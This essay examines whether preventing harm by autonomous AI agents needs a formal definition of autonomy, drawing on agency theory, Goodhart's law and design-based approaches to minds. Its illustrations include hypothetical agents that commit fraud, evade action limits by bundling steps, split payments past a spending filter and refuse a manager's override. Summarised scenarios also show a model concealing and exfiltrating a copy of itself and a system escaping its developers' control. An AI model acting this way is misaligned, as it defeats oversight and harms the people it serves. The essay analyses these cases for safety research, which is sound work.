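# Does preventing harm by autonomous AI agents require a formal definition of autonomy?

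## What the dispute is about

An autonomous AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by acting in the world, for instance by sending messages, running programs or spending money, without a person directing each step. Some researchers hold that nobody can reliably keep such systems from doing harm until "autonomy" has a formal definition. By this they mean a definition in mathematics or logic that determines whether, or how far, any system described in its terms is autonomous. They consider diagrams and prose inadequate for this purpose. Others answer that engineers make systems safe by stating requirements and testing designs against them, and that definitions result from good theories rather than precede them.

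Developers need an answer because they have to decide how much to leave to an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from capability, so even a very capable agent may have to ask before it pays for anything. If a developer needs a formal definition to set an agent's level of autonomy safely, she should wait until theorists produce one. If a list of permissions and a demanding set of tests are enough, waiting would mean giving up a product for little added safety.

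Regulators face the same question when they set legal thresholds. The think tank interface argues in a policy brief that responsibility should shift towards developers as agents gain autonomy and users lose control. Its model is the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. Such a rule works only if a court can tell whether a given agent has reached the threshold.

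Suppose a company tells a software agent to get an employee to a conference for at most £500, and gives it email, a web browser and a company card. Nobody involved intends harm. What can go wrong depends a good deal on the kind of autonomy the agent has.

### Four senses of autonomy

In its weakest sense, "autonomous" means working unattended. Spiegel (2024) reports in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that AI engineers call a machine autonomous when it functions properly without direct human intervention. A travel-booking agent that is autonomous only in this sense could be a fixed script that runs overnight. If the airline's payment page times out, the script might keep retrying and leave the company with seven tickets by morning. The script would have made no choices, and the harm would have happened because nobody was watching.

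A more demanding sense of autonomy is deciding how to reach a given goal. Most current talk of "AI agents" uses this sense. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) finds that recent agents all split a given goal into subtasks and carry out each one without direct human intervention. The paper places systems on a scale according to what people control and what the system controls. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code. The travel agent is one level below the top, because people decide which tools exist (the email, the browser, the card) and the system decides which to use, when and how.

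Suppose the cheapest flight and room come to £560. The agent finds that the airline offers a student discount, claims that the employee is a student, and forges a letter of enrolment. The trip now costs £490, so the agent has met its goal within budget, but it has committed fraud. *What is autonomy and how does it lead to greater risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar case involving an imagined trading system. The system obeys its owners' instruction to trade only with the funds they allot, but it profits by trading ahead of the firm's customers and mining confidential conversations. Reviewers check it occasionally and see nothing obviously wrong.

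Autonomy can also mean generating one's own goals. In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, the cognitive scientist Beaudoin (2026) distinguishes top-level goals from derived ones. Buying a ticket and packing a bag are derived goals because they serve a trip. The wish to travel, perhaps to see a friend or attend a conference, is a top-level goal and does not come from the planning. In the example, the company supplies the top-level goal, and the agent derives all its other goals from it. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, do not consider such an agent autonomous, however cleverly it plans. They reserve the word for agents that produce goals from motivations, meaning standing preferences that are not themselves goals. In their example, greed does not specify a state of affairs to bring about, but it can lead to the goal of robbing a bank.

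The travel agent's designers might give it this sort of autonomy by building in a drive to become better at booking. Suppose the agent then decides to find out how airlines handle cancellations, so it buys and cancels forty tickets on the company card and loses the fees. Because no trip required this, a rule about acceptable ways of arranging trips might not cover it. Self-generated goals can also prevent harm. Beaudoin imagines a household robot that stops vacuuming when its owner collapses and sets itself the goal of summoning medical help.

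Choosing means and choosing goals are harder to separate than these cases suggest. In another scenario from the forum post, developers instruct a system to choose its own goals. It does so, earns money, and ends up controlling almost all the capital assets on earth. One can describe the system as setting its own goals or as obeying a very odd order exactly, and the post stresses the obedience. Anyone who defines autonomy by where goals come from has to decide whether such a system is autonomous.

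In the philosophical sense, autonomy means self-government, which requires more than having goals of one's own. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and Spiegel contrasts autonomous beings, which can prescribe the rules that govern their actions, with automata, which follow movements that someone else has programmed. *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* treats making one's own laws as the common core of the concept in biology, philosophy, ethics and law, and objects that loose usage in AI and robotics has deprived those fields of an important idea. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Wheeler requires an agent to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. A factory robot that sets itself the goal of recharging when its power runs low generates a goal, but it falls far short of Wheeler's standard.

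A self-governing AI agent that books company travel might decide that companies should not pay for short flights, and book a twenty-hour coach journey instead. When the manager overrules it, the agent weighs her order against its principle and refuses to comply. The booking itself does less harm than the loss of any ordinary way to correct it. In 2024, Spiegel saw no evidence of an AI that is autonomous in the sense of being responsible for what it does.

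People often use the same words to mean different things. In Mitchell and colleagues' paper, "fully autonomous" describes a system that can write and execute its own code beyond predefined constraints. In Wheeler's chapter, it describes a being with a life-plan. An agent that writes itself a program to compare fares comes close to meeting the first definition but is far from meeting the second. Systems that are autonomous only in the two milder senses can still do serious harm. Wheeler recounts how an Uber test car, which had no goals of its own, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself with a safety driver on board. According to the preliminary official report, the software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. About one second before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but automatic emergency braking was unavailable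 because the engineers had feared that false alarms would make the car behave erratically.

Researchers also disagree about whether autonomy comes in degrees. Luck and colleagues treat the generation of goals as all or nothing, at least in theory, but allow that independence from others varies. Wheeler builds on the philosopher Margaret Boden's view that an agent is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped its inner mechanisms, the more those mechanisms organise themselves rather than follow an outside design, and the more the agent can reflect on and change them. Anyone defining autonomy has to choose between a yes-or-no test and a scale, or perhaps several scales.

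### Kinds of definition

An informal definition uses ordinary language and examples, as in Mitchell and colleagues' phrase about splitting a goal into subtasks "without direct human intervention." It conveys the idea quickly but leaves some cases unclear. For example, it doesn't settle whether a human has intervened if the travel agent emails the employee to ask whether she prefers the morning flight.

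An operational definition gives a procedure for measuring autonomy instead of stating what it is. Luck and colleagues describe researchers who take autonomy to be the degree to which an agent achieves its goals without intervention. One could measure that by counting how often the travel agent stops to ask for help on each booking. An agent that asks once per trip would count as more autonomous than one that asks four times. This count is easy to get but can mislead, since an agent that never notices a problem, and so never asks for help, gets the top score. Luck and colleagues accept independence as a useful practical approximation to autonomy but insist that the two differ, since an agent with its own goals may still need help to achieve them.

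Legal definitions can be precise without mathematics. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive, updated in 2017, described autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in Wheeler). An official can usually decide whether a particular missile fits that definition. People settle doubtful cases by interpretation rather than calculation, because "select" and "intervention" keep their everyday meanings.

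For a formal definition, a compact example is that of Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*. They write in Z, a notation that software engineers use to specify programs in terms of sets. An object has a set of actions it can perform and a set of attributes. An agent is an object with at least one goal. An autonomous agent is an agent that also meets the condition

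*motivations* ≠ ∅,

which means that its set of motivations is not empty. Describe the travel agent in these terms, with the conference trip as its goal and no motivations, and the answer follows mechanically: it is an agent and it is not autonomous.

Luck and d'Inverno's definition relies on motivations, a basic type that they explain in English without giving it any internal mathematical structure. The modeller must therefore decide whether the reward that shaped a trained system counts as a motivation before applying the definition. Formality guarantees that everyone who accepts the same description of a system reaches the same verdict, but not that the description is right or that the concept is the one that matters for safety.

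Much of the recent formal work concerns agency, the capacity to act towards goals, rather than autonomy. An AI travel agent that needs approval for every click has agency but very little autonomy. Even the work on agency has no settled result, and *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls "agent" a slippery concept that is informally useful but has no commonly accepted formal definition.

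### What "requires" could mean

Much of the disagreement depends on how the verb is read. On the avoidance reading, agents will eventually cause harm without a formal definition, whatever their builders do. This is a very strong claim, and it looks false for some harms. If the bank refuses any charge that takes the company card above £500 in total, the travel agent cannot overspend on that card, whatever anyone means by autonomy. But the bank's limit does not prevent the forged letter, and a defender of the avoidance reading would say that there will always be other harms like it that the existing safeguards miss.

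On the assurance reading, an agent may behave well forever without a formal definition of autonomy, but no one can have good reason to be confident of this beforehand. Ten thousand bookings without a mistake do not show what a booking agent will do when an airline collapses and the cheap fares vanish. Luck and colleagues note that users will want guarantees that software acting for them will not lose them money through faulty or inept operation. They also observe that employers deal with the same worry about people by training a new employee, supervising some of her work, requiring her to ask when problems arise, and giving her more freedom as trust grows. Employers do this without defining autonomy, and how far that kind of assurance carries over to software is one of the points in dispute.

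On the help reading, a formal definition is useful but not necessary. *Agency from a causal perspective*, another Alignment Forum post, suggests that a better understanding of agency may let researchers evaluate whether a particular model is dangerously agentic, or design systems that are not agentic at all. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, offers a formal definition of agency as a tool against mesa-optimisation, in which a trained system pursues its own objective instead of the one its developers trained it for. One can support both projects without thinking that they must succeed before harm can be prevented.

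The readings differ in strength, which affects what counts as evidence. If harm could not be avoided without a definition, nobody could be justifiably confident of avoiding it without one, so the avoidance reading implies the assurance reading. A single convincing case of assurance without a definition would therefore count against both, at least for the harm and the kind of agent in that case, but not against the help reading. The answer also depends on the sense of autonomy. Builders could need a formal account of self-government, but they plainly don't need one of working unattended, because they could check whether an agent was unattended from a log of when people were at their desks.

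### The main positions

The dispute seems to have no founding exchange in print, so readers have to piece together its sides from works that are often about something else. The case for formality begins with the claims that prose is ambiguous and that a proof needs formal statements to work on. Luck and d'Inverno chose a formal language for both reasons, but their aim was to build reliable models, and they did not claim that safety depends on using one. The design-oriented approach studies agents through the requirements they must meet and the architectures that could meet them. It puts theory before definitions. As Beaudoin writes, "Definitions summarize theories; they do not replace them."

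Other writers doubt that autonomy is the right concept to focus on. The forum post with the trading system calls it mostly a red herring when people argue over whether a risk is "actually" misuse. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the computer scientist Bryson suspects that robots that determine their own behaviour are an anthropomorphic myth, and holds that systems engineering is obligatory for every artefact, including AI. Mitchell and colleagues take autonomy seriously, but they define full autonomy in a sentence of English rather than in mathematics. They argue that risks to people grow as users cede control, and that developers should stop short of full autonomy.

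## The argument that safety needs formal definitions

People can argue for a formal definition of autonomy in at least four ways. These arguments start from different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not affect the others.

### Proofs and the terms in them

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases that testers didn't think of. One argument for formal definitions builds on this advantage over testing and has three premises: preventing harm reliably means having a guarantee that extends to untested situations, only a proof can provide that guarantee, and a proof about autonomous agents requires a mathematical definition of "autonomous". If all three hold, nobody can reliably prevent harm by autonomous agents until that definition exists.

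The third premise is the easiest to attack. A theorem needs definitions only for the terms it contains, and plenty of theorems about safe behaviour don't contain the term "autonomy". Suppose the company wants a proof that its travel agent will not commit fraud. "Fraud" is hard to define, but a good definition would cover the forged letter of enrolment whether the agent thought of it unprompted or a clerk dictated it.

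Even a word in a theorem can go without a definition. Modern axiomatic geometry doesn't define "point" or "line". The axioms state how points and lines relate, and the theorems follow from the axioms. Similarly, suppose that every autonomous agent on the company's network can pay only with the company card, and that the bank stops the card at £500. Then no autonomous agent on the network can spend more than £500, whatever "autonomous" means. Somebody still has to check that the assumption is true. They could check every program on the network, which would make the word "autonomous" redundant. If there are too many programs for that, they need a way to pick out the autonomous ones, and a definition would help.

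### Concepts that hold up under optimisation

John Wentworth works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he makes an argument that appeals to people who don't care about proofs. He starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy for something valuable stops being a good proxy once people optimise for it, and illustrates it with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, so it produced huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. They then switched to rewarding total weight, and it produced lumps of steel.

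Wentworth disputes the common view that every measure is an imperfect proxy and will eventually fail like this, and he gives a counterexample from electronics. Engineers trying to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal ones. An eavesdropper still recovers information by using more complicated statistics. If the engineers had instead ensured zero mutual information, no eavesdropper could have learned anything about the internal signals from the radio signal.

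A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose the internal signal *X* takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the strength of the leaked signal *Y* is *X*². The correlation is zero, because the cases where *X* is 1 cancel those where it is −1. Yet an eavesdropper who picks up *Y* = 0 knows the internal signal exactly. Mutual information is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))],

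where the sum runs over all pairs of values that can occur together. It measures how much, on average, seeing one signal reduces uncertainty about the other. Here it comes to about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify *X* completely. It is zero only when the two signals are statistically independent.

Wentworth calls a mathematical formulation of a concept its "true name" if it keeps working as intended under heavy optimisation. He argues that powerful AI systems will optimise hard for whatever targets their developers give them, and that approximate concepts break down under that pressure. He concludes that developers need the true names of the concepts their safety measures rely on.

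Wentworth doesn't apply this to autonomy, but he easily could. Suppose the company wants to limit the travel agent's autonomy, which it measures by counting the actions the agent takes without approval. An action is one use of a tool, such as opening a web page, sending an email or charging the card. Rebooking a team after a cancelled flight normally takes 40 actions, and the company now allows only 10. The agent writes a script that performs all 40 steps, then runs it, and the company's software records that as a single action. By this measure the agent has become far less autonomous, although it sends the same emails and makes the same charges as before.

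If the developers keep whichever version completes the most bookings within the limit, they will unintentionally select for bundling, even if the agent isn't trying to escape control. They can try to fix the measure, as the planners did. Counting the lines of the script fails because one line can repeat a step forty times. Counting the payments and messages that leave the company works better, but the agent can still put forty tickets in one order or reach many people with one email to a mailing list.

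One might object that no real formulation is exact. A reader of *Why Agent Foundations?* pointed out that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. Suppose that a proxy *v* is never further than ε from the true value *u*, for any option at all. Let *a* be the option that scores best on the proxy and *b* the option that is truly best. Then

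*u*(*a*) ≥ *v*(*a*) − ε ≥ *v*(*b*) − ε ≥ *u*(*b*) − 2ε.

The option chosen by the proxy is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one, however hard anyone optimises. A slightly inaccurate measure is harmless if its error is small everywhere. The action count fails this condition. It was a fair guide to the agent's effects while the agent took one step at a time, but it is wrong by 39 for the script, and a limit on the count rewards the agent for finding such cases.

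The measures that failed were also formal, which is a problem for using this argument to demand a formal definition of autonomy. Zero correlation is as mathematical as zero mutual information, and "the number of tool calls without approval" is precise enough for a computer to calculate. Wentworth asks for much more than formality. He wants researchers to prove, "both empirically and mathematically", that systems which satisfy a formulation also have the other properties that people expect of the concept. A formal definition of autonomy could fall well short of that standard.

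Some robust limits also don't use the concept of autonomy. The agent can't get around the bank's cap on total card spending by bundling purchases, because forty charges of £12 add up to the same amount as one charge of £480. The company would still need other limits for emails, personal data and contracts.

### Failures that nobody can repeat

A third argument is that builders of very capable agents may not be able to rely on trial and error. An engineer who can repair a failed design and try again may need very little theory, but this works only if people notice the failures and survive them able to try again. Some failures of very capable agents might meet neither condition, so their builders would have to know beforehand how the agents will behave. That takes a theory, and a theory of autonomous agents has to define autonomy.

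*Why Agent Foundations?* gives two reasons to expect failures that nobody notices in time because the early results look fine. Wentworth considers a system trained on human judgements of what is good and bad. If people mistakenly label something bad as good, training will favour the mistake, and the system will learn to produce things that merely look good. Even if all the labels are right, the system may learn a goal that matches them in training but not elsewhere. He compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced humans who use condoms.

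Wentworth also admits that people sometimes solve such problems without the theory. Competitive markets and reputation dealt with bad nails long before economists had robust mathematical models of either. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. He replies that people also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, often with disastrous results, because it is rarely obvious which parts of a working arrangement matter. His claim is about how much anyone can safely rely on luck so, in the terms used earlier, he supports the assurance reading of "requires" and gives up the avoidance reading.

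The nail example shows that the strength of the argument depends heavily on how serious a failure would be. A builder who buys bad nails goes to another shop, and buyers and sellers learned what a good nail was through thousands of such small failures. Similarly, if the travel agent buys and cancels forty tickets, the company loses the fees, corrects the agent and tries again. The argument is much stronger for a system that could disable the computers its developers would use to stop it, because they might not get a second attempt.

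Even then, builders who need a theory in advance do not necessarily need one that begins by defining autonomy. If Beaudoin is right that definitions summarise theories, they would produce the definition near the end. They can also make some dangerous failures repeatable by giving the agent a dummy card and a simulated airline. That helps only if the agent behaves in the simulation as it would in real use, and Wentworth doubts that kind of generalisation.

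Alex Altair (2025) describes foundational research on agency as "not really math, not really science" in the title of *Agent foundations*. Critics of such research answer that a researcher who cannot think of a relevant experiment cannot discover that her theory is about the wrong thing, and may spend years proving correct theorems within it. If builders have only one attempt, an untested theory is a poor basis for it, and adding a formal definition to the theory does not test it.

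### Words that change their meaning

An argument can fail because it uses "autonomous" in two senses. Someone might argue that the AI travel agent is autonomous because it books trips without approval at each step, that autonomous beings are responsible for what they do, and that the agent, not the company, is therefore responsible for the forged letter. Each premise is acceptable in one sense of "autonomous", but no single sense makes both acceptable, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

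The fourth argument for formality generalises from cases like this. A safety argument fails if a key word changes its meaning partway through. "Autonomy" is liable to change meaning in this way, often without people noticing. A formal definition would fix the meaning, so safety arguments about autonomy need one.

Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked a closely related habit among AI programmers, the use of "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine explains these as names for what programmers would like a program to do rather than for what it does. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces McDermott's best-known example, in which a researcher calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND and so assumes what he was supposed to show. McDermott advises him to call it G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anybody that it implements some part of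 understanding. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the example in her list of fallacies about AI.

*Truly Part of You* applies the same test to a program that represents the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbols HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second symbol G1073, the program records that happiness is a G1073. Most of the program's apparent knowledge came from the English words, which only the programmer could read.

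This example is a problem for anyone who sees formal notation as the cure. McDermott was criticizing computer programs, which were already formal, and the programmers still fooled themselves. Formal definitions of autonomy do just as badly on his test. Luck and d'Inverno define an autonomous agent as an agent with motivations. With the names replaced by arbitrary symbols, an autonomous agent becomes a G2, which is a G1 whose set of G3s is not empty. The formula is as exact as before, but without the English word "motivations", which made the original persuasive, nobody would use it to decide whether to let a machine spend a company's money unsupervised.

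McDermott did not think that more logic was always better, either. In *A critique of pure reason* (1987), he criticised a programme that Patrick Hayes had proposed in 1978 for writing down commonsense knowledge in first-order logic.

Nora Ammann makes a more recent complaint about vague words in *"Dirty concepts" in AI alignment discourses*. She takes the idea from a talk by Javier Gomez-Lavin about research on working memory. He claims that cognitive scientists often smuggle philosophically loaded notions such as volition into the term. Their papers' introductions discuss working memory in this rich sense, while the methods sections measure something much narrower. If working memory includes volition, it covers nearly all of cognition and no longer explains much as a distinct mechanism.

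Ammann sees the same pattern in AI alignment, with "agency" as her main example. Writers sometimes use "agent" as it is used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, sometimes as in biology, and sometimes as in philosophy or psychology. They can exploit this ambiguity when they describe AI risk in general terms. She lists other dirty concepts, including values, planning, deception and autonomy.

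Ammann's diagnosis supports the fourth argument, but her remedy does not. She suggests doing for agency what Gomez-Lavin proposes for working memory, which is to search a large number of papers for their operational definitions of the term and map how they relate. The aim is to keep track of the term's many meanings rather than insist on one. A reader of her post has a proposal that would take less work, in which each paper spells out which implications of a term it relies on or refers to a document that does. His model is the process the Internet Engineering Task Force uses to write the internet's technical standards.

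Careful prose is enough to expose the equivocation on "autonomous" in the argument about the forged letter. Replacing the word with "able to book trips without approval at each step" in both premises turns the second into a claim that few people would accept. Prose may be less reliable in an argument with fifty steps, where a reader can lose track of a definition, and there a formal notation that a computer can check has an advantage.

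### Tables, democracy and goal-directedness

All these arguments assume that the relevant concept can have a formal definition. Alignment researchers debated this when discussing goal-directedness, a system's tendency to pursue goals. Adam Shimi had compared two ways of studying it. The forward approach starts from philosophical intuitions about goal-directedness, formalises them, and checks whether the result supports the usual arguments about AI risk. The backward approach starts from the risk arguments and works out what property they rely on. Shimi favoured the forward approach because he thought the risk arguments depended entirely on the intuitions, so working backwards would only lead to the property that the forward approach was already trying to formalise.

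A commenter replied that nobody should expect a formal definition of agency, since tables and democracy have none either, and philosophers have spent centuries failing to formalise knowledge and morality. He recommended that researchers treat agency as a loose cluster of traits and ask what kinds of thinking dangerous agents would share, such as making long-term plans. They should also ask which of those traits add a lot to the danger but little to the usefulness, and could then try to design training that prevents those traits from arising. This approach aims directly at safety and does not require a definition of agency.

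Shimi accepted much of this but still thought that goal-directedness probably had a core that researchers could adapt to different uses. His model was the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who has written on knowledge and causation. Halpern works through the philosophers' puzzles, formalises a core idea, and then adjusts it to the problem at hand, even if the result looks odd by the standards of ordinary language.

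The comparison with tables weakens Shimi's argument less than it seems to. The everyday word "information" covers gossip, railway timetables and much else, and has no more of a formal definition than "table" does. Yet mutual information is the right concept for the engineers with the leaking radio. A concept can be hard to define in general and still have an excellent formal version for one job. The commenter is still partly right, because a definition that suits one job may not suit the next. So there may be several useful formal definitions of agency or autonomy, and no single one that safety work has to wait for.

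In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (2021), Shimi later withdrew his case against the backward approach and drew requirements for a definition from its intended uses. One use concerns convergent subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, which would help with almost any final goal. A system with little goal-directedness should not have these subgoals, so a definition is wrong if it gives a low rating to a system that resists being shut down. The definition must also cover systems that are merely competent. AlphaGo is very good at Go without playing optimally, and an average chess player is trying to win even when he loses. Shimi also wanted the definition to rate systems that seek a person's approval as less goal-directed than systems that simply maximise something, although he admitted that he could not yet give a convincing reason.

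He warned separately, in *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, that researchers with a mathematical background, himself included, can come to prefer an inaccurate formal version of an idea to the accurate informal one, and then forget the informal one. The action count would be an example if the company looked only at the number and stopped asking what the agent was doing. *Conceptual Engineering*, an essay on the philosophical method the commenter appealed to, goes further and rejects the belief that concepts have necessary and sufficient conditions at all. If the essay is right, that would be a problem for anyone trying to capture the ordinary meaning of "autonomy". It matters less to someone willing to replace that meaning with a more useful one, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* has since tried to do for goal-directedness with a formal measure.

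### From "some concept" to "autonomy"

Even if one of the four arguments succeeds, and no one can be confident in a safety measure unless it rests on a precisely formulated concept, that concept need not be autonomy. Different safety measures might depend on different formal concepts, just as all people have mothers without all having the same mother.

Wentworth does not include autonomy in his list of concepts that he expects researchers to need, though he leaves the list open. It includes optimisation, goals, world models, abstraction, counterfactuals and embeddedness, which roughly means that an agent is part of the world it acts on. As possible targets for a safe system, he suggests human values, "do what I mean" or corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it.

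A defender of the argument would still have to show that the harms people fear from AI agents have something in common, that the common factor is autonomy, and that no narrower concept would serve as well. *Decomposing Agency* gives a reason to doubt this. People tend to picture a future AI agent as a very clever human and then adjust the picture, so they assume that "AI agents" form a natural class. If they do not, a definition of autonomy based on the human case might group very different dangers together and leave others out.

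The Effective Altruism Forum post that includes the trading system offers a way to test this. It describes four imaginary disasters in 2028 and discusses which of the systems are autonomous. In the first, the trading system breaks the law, which the post classes as closer to a badly specified goal than to autonomy.

In the second, a terrorist group or hostile state asks a system to plan how to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner, and to present the plan before carrying it out. The system plans to kidnap an official and arranges a trial run to test the plan. It picks a person more or less at random, lures him with forged emails, disables his phone and has contractors lock him in a room, telling them it is organising a surprise birthday party. The users decide the plan is too risky, shut the system down and erase the logs. The man is left without food or water, and nobody knows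 he is there.

In the third disaster, laboratory testers ask a partly trained model to build an autonomous version of itself. The model hides what it is doing and gets a copy onto a drive, and the copy later escapes to the internet. The testers report that the model failed. The copy reasons that it must be malevolent, since people have widely condemned and banned autonomous AI, and starts to hide and gather resources. According to the post, this is what most people mean by full autonomy, yet the system was doing what the testers had asked.

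In the last scenario, a system told to choose its own goals ends up with nearly all the world's capital. At first it checks in with its developers often and its goals seem harmless. Within months its developers rarely hear from it and no longer know how to send it instructions, but they keep quiet because it pays their company large dividends.

The kidnapping shows why the post calls autonomy mostly a red herring in arguments about misuse. The group's purpose was criminal, but it never ordered the trial run, so the death would be an accident in the course of misuse. Deciding how autonomous the system was would not make the death purely an accident or purely misuse. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that autonomy never matters to safety, but we can also test the scenarios more broadly by asking what would have prevented each disaster.

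The firm could have cut off the trading system's access to customers' orders and private conversations. The laboratory could have investigated an unexplained one-terabyte file. Neither measure requires a view about autonomy. In the kidnapping, the group already had a sensible rule that the system should present its plan before acting. The rule failed because it did not specify whether a trial run counted as carrying out the plan. A more precise definition of "carrying out the plan", rather than of "autonomy", would have helped there.

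The final scenario is the defender's strongest case. The developers approved the system's early steps, and each looked harmless, so a list of forbidden actions might not have caught the problem. They lost the ability to direct the system, and a precise measure of that loss could have warned them while they could still act. One could call this a measure of autonomy, but it would differ from a measure of how much a system acts without step-by-step direction. A system might work unattended for a year and still stop as soon as someone told it to, while another might ask permission every hour and ignore the answer. Measuring action without step-by-step direction would rank the first system as more dangerous, though the developers would have far more reason to worry about the second.

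## Diagrams, prose and the case from design practice

A designer can deal with both of those systems without deciding which is more autonomous. She writes down what a system must do, including stopping when someone tells it to, and looks for a design that does it. The philosopher Aaron Sloman and his former doctoral student Luc Beaudoin have studied minds in roughly this way for decades. Their work is the best developed alternative to starting with a definition, but it consists largely of prose and diagrams, which advocates of formal definitions distrust.

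### Requirements first

In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) describes theorising, designing, implementing and experimenting as a cycle. A researcher begins with everyday ideas about beliefs, desires and intentions, which suggest a design. Exploring the design reveals features that the everyday ideas didn't cover, so she revises those ideas and tries again.

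Sloman calls a set of requirements a niche. Several designs may suit the same niche, just as many kinds of animal survive in different ways, and comparing the designs usually produces a list of trade-offs rather than a yes or no. He therefore wants to replace the question "What is a mind?" with questions about how many kinds of mind there are and how their architectures and abilities differ. The question "Is the travel agent autonomous?" can be split up in the same way, into questions such as whether it can form goals nobody gave it and whether it can drop a plan when circumstances change.

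In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) apply the method to a small imaginary problem. Robot babies move about in a nursery surrounded by ditches. Their batteries run down, they fall ill, and they start hitting each other when a room gets crowded. Simple robot nannies report problems to a nursemaid, a stationary machine outside the nursery, which sends back instructions.

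The nursemaid cannot deal with every report at once, so the design includes a filter with a variable threshold to stop minor reports from interrupting the rescue of a baby at the edge of a ditch. If a baby dies before help arrives, the nursemaid should give up the goal of saving it and cancel the instructions that served that goal, so it needs a record of which actions serve which goals.

Working through such cases also led Beaudoin and Sloman to describe goals by several properties instead of a single strength that determines which goal wins. A goal's insistence is a quick, rough estimate of its importance and urgency, and it affects whether the goal gets any attention. Urgency can be either the time left before it is too late, as with catching a five o'clock train, or the rate at which delay makes things worse, as when a student loses five points for each day an essay is late.

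Beaudoin and Sloman also doubt that all of a person's goals fit on one scale. If a single number measured the worth of each goal, anyone who ranked goal *a* above *b* and *b* above *c* would also rank *a* above *c*. They say that people's goals are not always ordered this way. One goal may serve a person's health and another her friendships, with no common unit for comparing them.

Beaudoin was still writing the nursemaid program when this proposal appeared. The plan was to build it, criticise it, and repeat the cycle with a harder scenario. His thesis, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents*, followed in 1994. He later described it as a study of what a system needs to generate, manage and pursue goals when time, information and computing power are all short.

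### Where goals come from

Beaudoin returned to the subject in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, where he argues that researchers have studied how agents pursue goals much more than how agents come to have them. Planning explains derived goals, but not the top-level goals they serve.

He answers that a mind contains many "motivator generators", mechanisms that run side by side and produce goals, standards and likes or dislikes in response to what the agent perceives, remembers or notices about itself. A person might remember an unanswered email, worry about a child and become curious about an odd noise within the same minute, without reasoning her way to any of these concerns. She can then assess, combine or suppress them through deliberation.

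The household robot example shows how this differs from ordinary planning. When the robot's owner collapses, a program that only plans for its assigned task would consider the fall only as far as it affected the vacuuming, and might plan a route around her. In Beaudoin's architecture, a generator responds to the signs of distress by producing a new motivator to summon medical help. If the motivator's insistence is high enough, it interrupts the vacuuming, and the robot only then starts planning how to reach a phone. In another version of the example, the robot detects an intruder and generates the goal of protecting its owner.

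A sceptic could build a robot that behaves identically but has one permanent goal, to keep the household safe and clean. Summoning help would then be a derived goal. Nobody could tell the two robots apart by watching them, so whether a robot generates top-level goals must depend on its internal design. Beaudoin accepts this and says his questions about autonomous agents are architectural, not merely behavioural.

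These questions are easier to answer for a program designed in separate parts than for a trained neural network, in which nobody has labelled the part that produces goals. Sloman saw this difficulty in 1996, when he noted that experimenters had used simulated evolution to produce neural networks that controlled robots successfully but seemed impossible to understand. He thought higher-level descriptions of such systems might exist if researchers could develop the right concepts, but he did not claim to have found them.

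Beaudoin wrote his essay to explain minds, not to prevent harm. He mentions alignment only in passing, as one of the questions that a future system with goals, standards and attitudes would raise. His remark that definitions summarise theories is about how sciences make progress, so anyone who uses it in an argument about safety also has to claim that such progress would prevent harm, which isn't obvious. The mechanism that makes the robot defend its owner from a burglar could also make it tackle a grandson who lets himself in at night, and knowing where the goal came from would not prevent that.

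### Two programs that fit one diagram

An advocate of formal definitions can object that a diagram of boxes and arrows does not determine what a system will do. No one seems to have published quite this objection to Sloman and Beaudoin, but McDermott's complaint about wishful names comes close, because labelling a box PLANNER can mislead its author just as easily as calling a loop UNDERSTAND.

A diagram of the travel agent might show four boxes in a row, labelled "goal", "planner", "spending filter" and "action", with an arrow from each box to the next. The goal in this example is again a conference trip for at most £500. This time the bank sets no limit on the card, so the agent's own software has to control spending. A travel site offers the cheapest flight and room as a package for £560.

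One program that fits the diagram has a filter that adds up everything the trip has cost so far. When the planner proposes the package, the filter holds the payment because it would take the total above £500. The agent then emails the manager for permission. The email leaves through the "action" box, and the manager's answer comes back as a revised goal with a larger budget.

Another program fits the diagram equally well, but its filter checks each payment separately, and its planner discards any plan that includes a payment above £500. It buys the flight for £310 and the room for £250. Both payments pass, so the company spends £560 without anyone asking the manager. Someone reading the card statement might not notice anything odd, since many people book flights and hotels separately.

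If *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ are the payments for a trip, the filter in the program that asks enforces

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ≤ 500

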